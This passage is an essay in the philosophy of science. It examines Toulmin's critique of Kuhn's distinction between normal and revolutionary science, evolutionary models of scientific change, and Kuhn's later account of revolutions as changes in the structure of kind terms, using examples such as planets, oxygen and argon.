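Toulmin argued mainly by comparison with geology, and *Toulmania '53* (Dresow, 2024) describes this argument as an influential criticism of Kuhn. In the early nineteenth century, the French anatomist Georges Cuvier noticed abrupt breaks in the rock and fossil record and attributed them to catastrophes. His opponents, the uniformitarians, the best known of whom was Charles Lyell, followed James Hutton in assuming that the same causes had always shaped the earth in the same way. According to Toulmin, Cuvier was right about the breaks but wrong to treat his catastrophes as supernatural events, too sudden and violent to explain physically.

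In Toulmin's account, the two sides then moved closer together. In Chile, Darwin saw that a recent earthquake had shifted strata by as much as twenty feet, which convinced Lyell that past earthquakes might have been more severe than he had supposed. Meanwhile Louis Agassiz, who developed Cuvier's theory at Harvard, found that he needed more and more catastrophes, and smaller ones, to fit the evidence. Eventually there were so many small catastrophes that they showed regularities of their own, and geologists could look for their mechanisms as they would for anything else. The catastrophists did not see at once that this seemingly harmless adjustment had destroyed their contrast between normal and catastrophic change.

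Toulmin claimed that Kuhn was following Agassiz. In Toulmin's account, Kuhn first described revolutions as happening to a science about once in two hundred years and leaving supporters of the old and new theories unable to understand each other. Kuhn later became interested in much smaller breaks that might occur in every generation, which Toulmin called micro-revolutions. If they do occur that often, they are how science ordinarily grows rather than interruptions to its growth. *More on Stephen Toulmin and Kuhn* (2018) quotes Toulmin's remark in his book *Human Understanding* (1972) that Kuhn had "quietly abandoned the central distinction" of his theory. Kuhn denied that he had retreated.

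Toulmin's history of geology is too simple. Cuvier doubted that the causes now at work could have produced his catastrophes, but he described them as physical events, such as floods. Agassiz went on believing in separate acts of creation until he died in 1873. Darwin did not count the Chilean earthquake as evidence for catastrophism. He reported a rise of about ten feet at most, and argued that a long series of such jolts could have raised the Andes. That argument would have suited Toulmin's case better than the story he told, because it explains a mountain range by many sudden but modest changes.

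### Reasons for changing one's mind

If revolutions made communication impossible, the people who lived through one should have noticed. Toulmin pointed out that many physicists worked from 1890 to 1930, through the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's. They seemed unaware of any breakdown in communication, and many could later give their reasons for changing their minds. Toulmin thought that on Kuhn's original account they could only have reported a conversion or a cause, such as that they no longer saw nature as before, that Einstein was very persuasive, or that their jobs had depended on it.

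Toulmin named none of these physicists, and the reasons people give afterwards for changing their minds may not be the ones that moved them. H. A. Lorentz provides better evidence because he did not change his mind. In *The Theory of Electrons* (1909) he explained Einstein's theory clearly and remarked that Einstein "simply postulates what we have deduced", with some difficulty, from the equations of the electromagnetic field. He still believed in the ether. Evidently a physicist could understand the new framework well enough to compare it with his own and still prefer his own.

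Toulmin thought such comparisons were possible because both sides shared what he called selection procedures, the rules by which scientists choose between theories. He accepted that these rules also change, as Lakatos had shown for standards of mathematical proof, but he thought they change slowly. McMullin's deep revolutions, in which the criteria for judging theories change as well, would be the hardest cases for his account.

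Kuhn replied that he had written of partial communication, and that Toulmin had turned this into complete incomprehension. He admitted that his book had named partial communication without analysing it. He said that revolutions are no more total in science than in the rest of life, but that historians who recognise the continuities still speak of revolutions.

This is a fair answer, and it exposes a gap in Toulmin's argument. Toulmin held that Kuhn had recognised revolutions by their absoluteness, so once we admit that no change is absolute, only changes "differing from one another in degree" remain. But a change can differ in kind from others without being absolute. A divorce differs in kind from a quarrel, even though the former spouses may still share children, friends and a mortgage, and can usually give reasons for divorcing. Kuhn's 1962 definition already allowed for partial revolutions,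 so a change can meet it while leaving a great deal in place.

### Tidal waves and erosion

Kuhn thought the comparison with geology was entirely appropriate, but he drew the opposite conclusion from it. Geologists had argued about whether catastrophes had natural causes, and he agreed that the naturalists had won. But they had also argued about whether sudden and destructive events, such as earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, had played a major part in shaping the earth, and the uniformitarians lost that argument. Afterwards geologists recognised both gradual and sudden change as natural. "Even today", Kuhn wrote, "we do not treat tidal waves as special cases of erosion." He complained that Toulmin had no right to say catastrophes had become "uniform", since an event can obey laws and still be sudden.

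Kuhn was right about geology, and later research has strengthened his case. In 1980 a group led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that an asteroid impact caused the extinctions at the end of the Cretaceous, and most geologists now agree. The impact obeyed the laws of physics and left a thin layer of iridium around the world, but it differed from sedimentation in more than speed.

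How much this helps Kuhn depends on which geological events scientific changes resemble. Tidal waves and erosion have different causes, because an earthquake under the sea can set off the one, while wind, rain and ordinary surf do most of the other. Earthquakes of different sizes have the same sort of cause. If *N* is the number of earthquakes in a region that reach at least magnitude *M* in a given period, then roughly

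log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*,

where *a* depends on how active the region is and *b* is usually close to 1. Each additional unit of magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer, and nothing in the formula marks the point at which a tremor becomes a catastrophe.

Kuhn therefore needed to show that revolutions differ from normal research in kind, not just in degree. As an example, he said that Bohr's theory of the hydrogen spectrum was revolutionary, but Arnold Sommerfeld's theory of the spectrum's fine structure (the splitting of its lines into closely spaced ones) was not. But clear cases like these can also differ only in degree, as a great earthquake differs from a slight one. They don't answer Toulmin's question of how large a break between generations must be before it counts as a revolution. Kuhn's suggestion that scientists can correct a law piece by piece, but not a definition, would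 help him more, because it concerns how the change happens rather than how big it is.

Toulmin had to show that all scientific changes happen in the same way. He could not rely on geology for this, because geologists had ended up with several mechanisms, so he turned to biology for a single one.

### Variation and selection

Toulmin proposed treating micro-revolutions as units of variation, meaning changes that somebody has suggested rather than changes that a science has already made. In each generation, scientists start from the accepted theories and suggest many variants. Only a small fraction survive and enter the body of ideas that the next generation learns. On this view, historians should ask why scientists put forward the variants they do and why some win acceptance, instead of asking how revolutions occur. These two questions correspond to the biological questions of where mutations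 come from and how natural selection works.

Toulmin distinguished the volume of innovation from its direction, and both from the selection of variants. Outside factors strongly affect the volume, which depends largely on the opportunities a society provides for original work. Selection is mostly up to the profession. Many scientists would like the profession alone to decide, though Toulmin suspected they could not reach this ideal. A government that doubles the number of posts in physics will probably get more new theories, but doing so does not determine which of them physicists will believe. The direction of innovation depends on both internal and external factors, because scientists take their ideas from many places. Darwin, for example, got part of his idea of natural selection from reading Thomas Malthus on human population.

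*Human Understanding* developed this sketch into a full theory. Scientists' ideas enter a common pool through journals, conferences and books, and then compete, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains. An idea may survive or die for social reasons as well as scientific ones. Losee's *Philosophy of Science and the Theory of Natural Selection* reports that Toulmin also compared a discipline to a species, since a discipline persists while its concepts come and go, just as a species persists while its members are born and die.

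The theory helps clarify the dispute between Kuhn and Popper. Toulmin thought they had talked past each other because Popper asked which considerations ought to decide between variants, while psychologists and sociologists ask which considerations actually do. But variation and selection alone do not imply that scientific change is gradual. Even Einstein's first paper on relativity was a variant of the physics of 1905 that physicists eventually selected. To conclude that science changes in small steps, Toulmin had to add that successful variants are small.

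### Fourteen generations

An example with invented numbers shows how small steps could amount to a revolution. Suppose that a field has 100 conceptual links, such as the link between burning and oxygen, and that each generation of scientists replaces 5% of them, old and new alike. After *k* generations, the share of the original links that survives is

0.95ᵏ.

After fourteen generations, fewer than half of the original links remain (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), though no generation dropped more than one in twenty. Scientists could always talk easily with their teachers, but those at the two ends of the series might have great trouble understanding each other. Similarly, people in neighbouring villages all across a country may understand each other's dialects even though people from opposite borders do not.

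A historian who compared only the beginning and the end might well report a revolution. But the comparison would give the same result if thirteen generations had changed nothing and the fourteenth had replaced 51% of the links at once. Telling these histories apart requires dating the individual changes, which Toulmin's paper does not do. His own example also fits the arithmetic badly. If a generation lasts twenty-five years, fourteen take 350 years, but his physicists went from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's within a single career.

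The calculation also assumes that scientists can replace one link and leave the others alone. Toulmin had given a good reason to doubt this in *The Philosophy of Science*, his book of 1953, which Dresow discusses at length. One of its examples is Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one medium into another:

sin *i* / sin *r* = *n*,

where *i* and *r* are the angles between the ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, before and after the light crosses it, and *n* is the refractive index. Toulmin argued that questions about refractive index have a meaning only as far as Snell's law holds. If physicists gave up the law, they would also lose the concept and every problem that they had stated with its help.

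Toulmin compared physics to a brick wall. Scientists usually work only on the top course, but occasionally they have to alter a lower one. Then the superstructure "has to be knocked down, too", and scientists discard a batch of concepts like phlogiston. Toulmin was already drawing something like a distinction between normal and revolutionary science nine years before Kuhn's book appeared. If the links in a field support one another like bricks, replacing 5% of them may have little effect in one generation but bring down half the wall in another.

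The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a similar difficulty in 1973. As Losee reports the objection, a species consists of similar individuals, each of which represents it. The concept of force is not an example of physics in the way that the racehorse Cigar is an example of a horse. A discipline contains concepts, theories, procedures and standards of very different kinds, and its concepts can solve problems only when they fit together. When one concept changes, its relations to the others must change too. This is a serious objection to treating a science as a population whose members come and go separately, though it leaves open how far a change in one concept usually spreads.

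### Whether scientists guess blindly

Most critics of the evolutionary model have focused instead on the origin of new ideas. Biological variation is blind, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to occur because the organism would benefit from it. Cohen objected that scientific variation is not blind. An egg or sperm cell has "no clairvoyant capacity" to mutate in the direction its descendants will need, whereas scientists invent new concepts to repair faults they have noticed in the old ones. Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher, made a similar objection in 1980. According to De Benedetto, who has proposed his own evolutionary model for mathematical concepts, both critics also held that variation and selection are not independent in science, because the problem a theory has to solve already influences which theories scientists think of.

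Toulmin admitted the difference but still thought the model was useful. The psychologist Donald Campbell tried to reduce it. He accepted that scientists do not guess at random, but maintained that all real growth of knowledge depends on blind trials. In a series of blind trials, later trials are no more likely to succeed than earlier ones, and none corrects another. Losee suggests that Kepler's search for the orbit of Mars is a promising example, since Kepler tried several ovals before arriving at the ellipse. But Kepler turned to ovals because observations placed Mars inside the circle he had tried earlier, so the ovals were corrections and do not meet Campbell's condition.

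Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, concede that if scientists guessed at random, it would be a miracle that an astronomer's new hypothesis is usually about something like asteroids. They argue that biological variation is also constrained, because mutations modify structures that already exist. Half a wing is no use for flying, but it may have helped its owner to trap insects, and later mutations could turn it into a wing. They compare the half-wing to scientists' rules of thumb for finding hypotheses, which they think mostly began as blind guesses. This may well be how scientists acquired their rules of thumb, but their guesses are still guided now, as Cohen and Thagard had said. Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian "blind" hypothesis formation revisited*, examined three attempts to reconcile guided guessing with the Darwinian analogy and rejected them all. She concluded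 that the two sides agree about the facts and disagree only about whether to call them Darwinian.

The American philosopher David Hull gave the model its most thorough defence in 1988. He described selection in general terms and treated biological evolution and scientific change as two instances of it, rather than comparing science directly with biology. In his account, replicators pass on their structure in copies. Interactors deal with their surroundings as wholes, and their success or failure determines which replicators get copied. Genes are the main replicators in biology, and organisms are among the interactors. In science, ideas are the replicators, and scientists and research groups are the interactors. These definitions don't require variants to arise blindly, so Hull could accept Cohen's objection and keep the theory.

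Losee describes how Hull's theory explains some facts about scientists' behaviour. A scientist succeeds when others use and acknowledge her results. Faked data harms anyone who builds on it, so scientists punish fraud more effectively than most professions police their members. They also fight bitterly over who discovered something first, which would be odd if they cared only about having good theories. Because Hull defined theories by descent, he did not count precursors whom nobody had read. Patrick Matthew published the principle of natural selection in 1831, but hardly anyone noticed, so Hull left him out of the history of Darwin's theory.

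These explanations are useful, but they rely more on the system of credit than on the comparison with genes and organisms. *Science and selection*, a paper in *Biology & Philosophy*, similarly finds that the distinction between replicators and interactors fits science much less well than biology, but that a more modest theory of selection can still explain how scientific communities organise themselves. Hull's definition of a theory by descent also doesn't show that theories change gradually, because a descendant may differ greatly from its ancestor.

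Whether variation is blind matters less to Kuhn's distinction than one might expect. Engineers have improved the bicycle deliberately and mostly in small steps, so guided change can be gradual. But guidance may also make change uneven. If Kuhn was right that scientists look for alternatives mainly in a crisis, they produce more variants when they trust the old theory least, and they aim them at its foundations. They may also become more willing to accept a radical proposal. The volume, direction and selection of innovation would all shift at about the same time, and Toulmin's model would produce something very like a Kuhnian revolution.

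### The pace of evolution

Natural selection can work at an uneven pace in biology too. In 1972, the year of *Human Understanding*, the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed the theory of punctuated equilibrium. They argued that most species in the fossil record change very little for millions of years, and that new ones usually arise in small, isolated populations over a few thousand or tens of thousands of years. That period usually takes up such a thin layer of rock that the new species seems to appear suddenly. Biologists still disagree about how common this pattern is, but it is compatible with natural selection, which acts on small, isolated populations as it does on any others.

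A science that evolved this way would have long quiet periods and short busy ones, as Kuhn claimed, but scientists would propose and select variants in the same way throughout, so the changes in the two periods would not differ in kind, as Toulmin argued. Kuhn did not object to biological comparisons as such, and later likened the branching of scientific specialties to the formation of species.

Even the rapid changes in punctuated equilibrium take many generations, whereas Einstein changed the concepts of time, length and simultaneity together in a single paper in 1905. Plants offer a closer parallel. In the nineteenth century, an American cordgrass crossed with a European one on the south coast of England, and the hybrid later doubled its chromosomes. This produced a new species that could not breed with either parent and spread over mudflats where neither had done as well. Selection determined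 how far it spread, but the variation was a single large step. Toulmin's model can accommodate theories that begin this way if he gives up the claim that micro-revolutions are the units of all scientific innovation.

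## Kuhn's small revolutions and changes of vocabulary

Toulmin had asked how large a conceptual break must be before it counts as a revolution. Kuhn replied that it need not be large, and that the same change can be a revolution for some scientists and an ordinary addition to knowledge for others. In *Reflections on My Critics*, his 1969 answer to the London papers, he said that one must first ask "for whom?" before deciding whether a development was normal or revolutionary.

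### A hundred scientists at a time

It is sometimes easy to tell which scientists a change was revolutionary for. Kuhn thought that Copernican astronomy was a revolution for everyone. Oxygen was a revolution for chemists, but to mathematical astronomers it was just another gas, unless, like Pierre-Simon Laplace, they also worked on chemistry and heat. But naming a subject usually does not identify a community. The study of heat belonged to different communities at different times, and sometimes to several at once. Kuhn said that if he were writing his book again, he would begin with the community structure of science.

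In *Scientific revolutions, specialization and the discovery of the structure of DNA*, Politi (2017) stresses that Kuhn's communities exist at several levels. The largest community contains all natural scientists. The next level consists of the professions, such as physicists and zoologists, followed by groups such as organic chemists and radio astronomers, and then by smaller groups. Kuhn thought that a typical community had about a hundred members, but in his Postscript he allowed for revolutions that affect fewer than twenty-five people. He expected many episodes to be revolutionary for nobody, many for a single small group, and a few for all of science.

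Politi uses these levels to explain why Maxwell's electromagnetic theory can seem both revolutionary and normal. In his view, it was a revolution for the separate communities that studied electricity and magnetism, which it merged, but not for classical physics as a whole. This history is doubtful, because few physicists of the 1860s can have belonged to only one of the two communities. Hans Christian Ørsted had found in 1820 that an electric current deflects a compass needle, and Faraday spent decades working on both subjects.

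Dividing science into small communities also changes what it means to say that normal and revolutionary science occupy separate periods. Suppose that physics consists of 200 communities, and that each has a revolution about once in fifty years, at times unrelated to the others. (The numbers are invented.) Physics as a whole then has four revolutions a year on average, and the chance that a given year has none is

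0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

or less than one in fifty. Toulmin, looking at the whole of physics, would see small breaks all the time. A historian of one specialty would see decades of quiet research and then an upheaval, as Kuhn described. Both would be right. Real revolutions are not independent of one another, since Kuhn allowed that one community's work can cause a crisis in another, so they would bunch together more than this. But the claim of separate periods now holds, at best, for specialties, and it no longer implies that a whole science such as physics alternates between two conditions.

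To apply the scheme, a historian has to identify the communities. In his Postscript, Kuhn suggested looking at who communicates with whom and who cites whom. Politi reports that Musgrave, one of the editors of the colloquium volume, objected in 1971 that scientists cite members of other communities for many reasons, so mechanically counting citations will not show which community a scientist belongs to. Politi thinks this objection is too harsh because citation analysis was then new.

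People often asked Kuhn whether some development had been normal or revolutionary, and he usually had to answer that he did not know. To classify a case, one has to know what the group was committed to before and after the change, and often how its members first reacted to it. Historians had studied few episodes that closely. Kuhn added that he did not need to be able to answer in every case, but that he did need to be able to answer in many more than he had so far.

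This is a reasonable defence of a difference in kind, because being unable to tell whether an episode was normal or revolutionary doesn't show that it was something in between. But Kuhn's admission weakens the claim that people can tell at the time which kind of science is under way. If historians need to know what a group was committed to after a change, scientists in the middle of that change lack part of the evidence.

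### Three pairs of discoveries

Kuhn tried to show what he had in mind by setting revolutionary developments beside normal ones. His first pair was Bohr's theory of the hydrogen spectrum and Sommerfeld's theory of its fine structure. Bohr supposed in 1913 that an electron in a permitted orbit does not radiate, although the accepted theory of electromagnetism said that it must. The permitted orbits were circles in which the electron's angular momentum *L* is a whole multiple of a fixed amount,

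*L* = *nh*/2π.

Sommerfeld let the orbits be ellipses, which required a second whole number to describe the electron's motion towards and away from the nucleus. He also let the electron's mass vary with its speed, as relativity demands. Some orbits with equal energies in Bohr's theory now had slightly different energies, which accounted for the closely spaced lines. Sommerfeld kept the assumptions that had shocked physicists in 1913 and worked out their consequences more fully. Kuhn thought the pair too extreme to be very instructive, because the two theories differ in too many ways and Bohr's affected so many people.

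Kuhn's electrical examples, Ohm's law and the Joule–Lenz law, are closer together. In his 1969 reply he explained why Ohm's law was revolutionary by going back to André-Marie Ampère. Electricians had treated the effects of currents and those of static charge as belonging together, and Ampère separated them. Kuhn called this a revolution, at least among French electricians. Ohm's law then required electricians to reunite concepts that they had learned to apply to current and charge separately, and they resisted it. Joule and Lenz could use the existing concepts unchanged. In these cases, a result is revolutionary if scientists had to regroup concepts they were already using, regardless of how important the result is.

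The last pair is oxygen and neon, two gases found in air. Kuhn held that Lavoisier's discovery of oxygen was revolutionary because it was inseparable from a new theory of combustion and acidity. He thought Priestley's discovery of the same gas was "surely" not revolutionary, and Carl Wilhelm Scheele's perhaps not. The discovery of neon in 1898 was normal, because chemists already had, from helium, the idea of an inert gas and the column of the periodic table where neon belonged. William Ramsay had predicted a gas between helium and argon a year before he and Morris Travers found neon.

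Kuhn left out argon, which is harder to classify. Ramsay and Lord Rayleigh announced it in 1894, when the periodic table had no column for it and chemists knew of no element that did not combine with anything. Its atomic weight seemed to put it after potassium, where it plainly did not belong, and Mendeleev suspected that it was really a form of nitrogen with three atoms in each molecule. Chemists eventually added a column and left every known element where it was. Argon surprised them far more than neon did, but it disrupted existing chemistry far less than oxygen had. Kuhn's remarks of 1969 leave it unclear whether the discovery was normal or revolutionary, but it counts as normal by the criterion he developed later.

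### Planets before and after Copernicus

Kuhn's later criterion was a change of vocabulary. In *What Are Scientific Revolutions?* (1981), he argued that a revolution changes both the criteria by which scientists apply certain words and the things to which they apply them. One of his examples was the battery that Alessandro Volta described in 1800, a pile of silver and zinc discs with wet cardboard between the pairs. Volta thought that the electricity came from the contact of the two metals, so for him a cell was a pair of touching discs, and the cardboard only connected one cell to the next. Later physicists traced the electricity to the action of the liquid on the metals, so for them a cell was two metals with liquid between them, which is a different part of the same pile.

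According to McDonough (2003), in the last fifteen years of his life Kuhn came to locate incommensurability in the translation of kind terms, which are words such as "dog", "planet" and "gold" that sort things into kinds. In *The Road Since Structure* (1990), his presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association, Kuhn called a community's structured set of kind terms its lexicon. He now distinguished revolutionary from normal science by whether a development requires a change in the structure of some part of the lexicon.

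The structure obeys what he called the no-overlap principle. Two kinds may not share members unless one of them contains the other. In symbols, for any two kinds *A* and *B*,

*A* ∩ *B* = ∅, or *A* ⊆ *B*, or *B* ⊆ *A*.

All spaniels are dogs, and no dogs are cats. If somebody found an animal that was both a dog and a cat, people would have to redesign part of their classification of animals, not just make up a new word. Kuhn's more realistic example was the platypus, which has fur and produces milk but has a beak and lays eggs.

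The word "planet" is his best case from science. To a follower of Ptolemy, a planet was a body that wanders against the background of the fixed stars. (Wray defines these planets as bodies that at times appear to move backwards, but the sun and moon never do.) To a follower of Copernicus, a planet was a body that goes round the sun. The members were:

- Ptolemaic planets: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn.
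- Copernican planets: Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn.

The Ptolemaic and Copernican classes of planets share five members. The Ptolemaic class also contains the sun and moon, and the Copernican class also contains the earth. Because neither class contains the other, a single lexicon cannot include both. Kuhn concluded that the Copernican statement "planets travel around the sun" cannot be translated into Ptolemaic language. With Ptolemy's list of planets, the statement would mean, among other things, that the sun travels around itself.

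A Ptolemaic astronomer could still understand a Copernican statement about planets, but he would have to learn the new use of "planet" as people learn a word in a foreign language, and then remember which use the people around him followed. Kuhn said that this produces bilinguals rather than translators. He borrowed an example from the linguist John Lyons, who pointed out that "the cat sat on the mat" has no exact French equivalent. French has separate words for several sorts of floor covering, and none of them applies to exactly the things that English speakers call mats.

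The discovery of Neptune required no change of this kind. In 1846 Johann Galle found the planet within a degree of the place Urbain Le Verrier had calculated from disturbances in the motion of Uranus. It was one of the most celebrated discoveries of the century, but astronomers only had to add a member to an existing class, without reclassifying any other body. Argon required more, since chemists had to add a new kind, but that kind shared no members with any old one.

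### Where the principle breaks down

Taken literally, the no-overlap principle is false. Some dogs are pets, but neither kind contains the other. Astronomers also accept overlapping kinds, since only some red giants are variable stars and many variable stars are not giants. Politi mentions work on star classification that makes this point at length. He also cites McDonough's objection that the periodic table is not the rigid hierarchy that Kuhn's account seems to require.

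Kuhn's unfinished book *The Plurality of Worlds*, published in 2022 in a volume edited by the philosopher Bojana Mladenović, suggests a way to repair the principle. Her *Editor's Introduction* explains that, for Kuhn, people learn a kind term together with the terms that contrast with it. When children learn what swans are, they also learn that swans are not ducks. One could therefore apply the principle only within a set of contrasting terms. "Dog" contrasts with "cat" but not with "pet", so the principle would allow dogs and pets to overlap. The two uses of "planet" would still conflict, because both are used to say what sort of heavenly body something is.

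Physics poses a worse difficulty because terms such as "mass" and "force" have no contrasting terms and are not subdivisions of anything. Kuhn called them singletons. Mladenović reports that he regarded them as the main sites of incommensurability in mature science, but that in some passages of his notes he doubted whether the no-overlap principle applies to all of them. According to Mladenović, Kuhn was still struggling to describe them properly when he died in 1996. So the principle explains the revolution in astronomy rather well, but it may not cover the change from Newton's mass to Einstein's, which was Kuhn's leading example of incommensurability in 1962.

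Kuhn held that people learn singletons along with laws, so nobody can grasp Newton's notion of force without *F* = *ma*. This brings back his older idea that a revolution gives up a law that had served partly as a definition. But he had admitted that laws serve as definitions to varying extents, so the criterion is least sharp in the most mathematical sciences.

McDowell (2025) also looks beyond classification, arguing that understanding an old scientific vocabulary means recognising the problems its lexicon developed to solve. On his reading, a term has its meaning in a working paradigm whose members keep extending the term from standard applications to new puzzles. If that is right, ordinary puzzle-solving also alters meanings a little. Kuhn could answer that extending a word to new cases is different from ceasing to apply it to old ones, and that answer seems good, at least in astronomy.

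### Degrees of conceptual change

Even when members move from one kind to another, the number that move may vary. In the 1580s Tycho Brahe proposed a system in which the sun and moon go round a motionless earth while the other five planets go round the sun. Those five count as planets for both Ptolemy and Copernicus. An astronomer could thus have gone from Ptolemy to Tycho by marking off those five as a group within the old planets, which the principle permits, and then from Tycho to Copernicus by adding the earth to that group.

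Kuhn could object to the second step, since for Tycho the earth and the heavenly bodies were contrasting kinds, so counting the earth as a planet was as bad as counting a dog as a cat. The objection is fair, and a break remains, but it is smaller than the one between Ptolemy and Copernicus. The rest of the reclassification was also gradual. Politi describes the Copernican lexicon as one in which the sun is a star, but Copernicus himself did not say that it was. Descartes did in the 1640s, a century later.

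In *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), Thagard ranked nine degrees of conceptual change from the slightest to the most drastic. Most of them have examples in astronomy.

| Degree | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding an instance | Neptune is a planet |
| 2 | Adding a weak rule, seldom used in explanations | Some comets have two tails |
| 3 | Adding a strong rule, often used in explanations | Planets move in ellipses |
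| 4 | Adding a part | Saturn has rings |
| 5 | Adding a relation between kinds | Pulsars are neutron stars |
| 6 | Adding a concept | Quasars |
| 7 | Giving up a distinction | The same laws hold on earth and in the heavens |
| 8 | Moving something to another branch of the classification | The earth is a planet |
| 9 | Changing the principle of classification | Species belong together by descent |

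The changes in Thagard's ranking are of different sorts, so they may not form a continuum. The first six are additions, while the last three involve giving something up. Thagard thought the two highest degrees were typical of revolutions and very hard to carry out piece by piece. So far the ranking supports Kuhn, who wanted to distinguish extending a lexicon from restructuring it.

But many changes above the line are trivial. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union created the class of dwarf planets for Pluto, Ceres and Eris. Until then textbooks had counted Pluto as a planet and Ceres as an asteroid. Pluto belongs to both the old class of planets and the new class of dwarf planets, but Jupiter belongs only to the first and Ceres only to the second. This reclassification violates the no-overlap principle as clearly as Copernicus's did, and Pluto moved branches on Thagard's scale just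 as the earth had. Yet astronomers didn't have to learn any new physics, and they calculated orbits as before.

Moving the earth was different because so much depended on its position. Aristotle's followers explained the fall of heavy bodies by their tendency to move to the centre of the universe, and that explanation no longer worked once the earth was a planet. But how much depends on a classification is a matter of degree. Wray also requires a disagreement about standards, which would exclude Pluto's reclassification, but such disagreement is a matter of degree too. The lexical criterion therefore separates additions from reorganisations fairly well, but it does not distinguish revolutions from the small reorganisations that every classifying science makes from time to time.

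The classification of the platypus is an example of a middling change. Mladenović credits its present classification to the Darwinian revolution. But Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire had grouped it with the echidna as monotremes in 1803, more than half a century before the *Origin*. Naturalists argued for most of the nineteenth century about whether it laid eggs and whether it was a mammal. They eventually accepted that a mammal can lay eggs, and left most of the classification of mammals as it was.

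### New specialties as new species

Kuhn's 1962 book ended by comparing the growth of science with biological evolution. In 1990 he added a second comparison. After a revolution, he said, there are usually more specialties than before. Some branch off from a parent, as sciences have repeatedly split from philosophy and from medicine. Others form where two fields overlap, as physical chemistry and molecular biology did. A field of this second kind rarely merges with either parent, though people often welcome it as a reunification of science. It becomes another specialty, with its own journals, its own society and often its own departments.

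For many years Kuhn had compared revolutions to mutations, but he now compared them to speciation, the formation of new species. A species keeps its own stock of genes because its members breed only with one another. Similarly, the members of a specialty share a lexicon that makes it easier to talk among themselves and harder to talk to outsiders. Kuhn suspected, with mixed feelings, that progress requires this isolation, because scientists can solve more puzzles with many narrow vocabularies than with a single common one. He offered no cases in which isolation had helped. Planck's discovery of the quantum, for which he combined mechanics, thermodynamics and electromagnetism, suggests that isolation can also hinder progress.

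The comparison with the formation of species means that Kuhn must give up one of the four claims in the sharp divide. Biologists usually cannot recognise that a species has formed until some time afterwards, and even then they cannot date it. Kuhn said that revolutions present very similar problems. If so, people living through a revolution are unlikely to know that they are in one.

Mladenović finds the same thought throughout Kuhn's late work. She reports that he blamed his earlier book for confusing the scientist's point of view with the historian's. Scientists in a dispute have had the same training and face the same anomalies, so they can always understand their opponents, and the changes look partial and gradual to them. A historian who reads Aristotle after more than two thousand years meets all the accumulated differences at once, and revolutions look swift and complete only from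 that distance. This is close to Toulmin's picture of small steps that add up to a revolution.

It is also unclear whether a new specialty has to overthrow anything. The British philosopher Alexander Bird used the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953, as a counterexample to Kuhn. According to Wray, Bird argued in 2000 that the discovery did not come out of a crisis and required little or no revision of existing paradigms, yet created major new fields. It therefore seems to be neither normal nor revolutionary. Wray agrees, but replies that Kuhn had room for other kinds of change. A discovery may give a new field its first paradigm, with no earlier one to replace. Wray puts the discoveries of DNA's structure and of X-rays in this class.

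Politi prefers to call the birth of a specialty a revolution for the scientists who take part in it. They replace the concepts and methods of their old field with new ones, even though the old field carries on without them. This use of the word is too broad. Someone who emigrates lives under a different constitution, but neither country has had a revolution. Crick had trained as a physicist, and physics was much the same after he left it. Wray is stricter and, on this point, closer to Kuhn. He holds that only a community can undergo a revolution, so astronomy had not had one when Tycho changed his mind. The first molecular biologists became a community by making the change, so there was no earlier community of molecular biologists that could have undergone it.

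The famous revolutions do not fit the comparison with speciation very well either. When a new species branches off, the parent species often survives alongside it, as biochemistry and genetics survived the rise of molecular biology. But no specialty carried on Ptolemy's astronomy after the seventeenth century, or the phlogiston theory after the early nineteenth. Kuhn's 1962 definition, in which an incompatible framework replaces an older one, describes those cases better than speciation does.

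### Whether Kuhn retreated

Toulmin accused Kuhn of retreating from large revolutions to small ones, partly on the basis of dates. He treated Kuhn's 1961 lecture on dogma as the original position and the 1962 book as a milder second one. Kuhn replied that he had written the lecture after the book, and that its first footnote explained how the two were related.

The 1962 text supports Kuhn on the size of revolutions. The revolutions it discusses include the discoveries of Uranus and of X-rays. In the introduction, Kuhn admits that calling discoveries revolutionary "strains customary usage", but does so anyway because their structure may be related to that of the Copernican revolution. Later, he extends his comparison with political revolutions to "the far smaller ones" that came with oxygen and X-rays. Toulmin was therefore wrong to say that Kuhn had begun with upheavals that happen once in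 two centuries, though a reader could overlook these passages because most of the memorable examples are large.

Kuhn's later criterion undermines this defence, because it excludes two of his three examples. Between 1690 and 1781 astronomers recorded Uranus at least seventeen times as a star. William Herschel then took it for a comet, and astronomers accepted that it was a planet only after they had tried for some months to fit a comet's orbit to it and failed. In his 1962 book Kuhn suggested that this small change in what astronomers expected to see had helped them to find so many asteroids after 1801. Even if it did, one object had only moved from one existing class to another, and the classes had not changed. Wray, who does not count either Uranus or X-rays as a revolution, says that Kuhn never changed his mind about which episodes were revolutions, and that no clear definition can fit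 them all.

The change from phlogiston to oxygen in chemistry still counts as a revolution under Kuhn's later criterion, which requires a reorganisation of kinds. Chemists who believed in phlogiston thought that a metal was a compound of phlogiston and the metal's calx, the powder left after roasting. Lavoisier made the metal an element and the calx a compound of the metal with oxygen. This was clearly a reorganisation of kinds, because simple and compound substances changed places. It was also small, since astronomers could ignore it. Kuhn can therefore say that he believed in small revolutions from the beginning and that some of them meet his later criterion.

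Kuhn did give up part of his position, but later than Toulmin thought. In 1962 he held that the change from one paradigm to another had to happen all at once or not at all. By 1990 he was saying that no change of lexicon "is ever vast", because people could not assess a new theory unless most of their vocabulary stayed the same. Hoyningen-Huene (2015), in *Kuhn's development before and after structure*, considers the theory of kind terms valuable for understanding what Kuhn meant by revolutionary science. According to a review of James Marcum's book *Thomas Kuhn's Revolutions*, Marcum regards the late evolutionary philosophy as an improvement on the 1962 book because it answers some of the most disputed points about incommensurability and avoids others. Both views are compatible with a retreat by Kuhn, since weakening a thesis often improves it.

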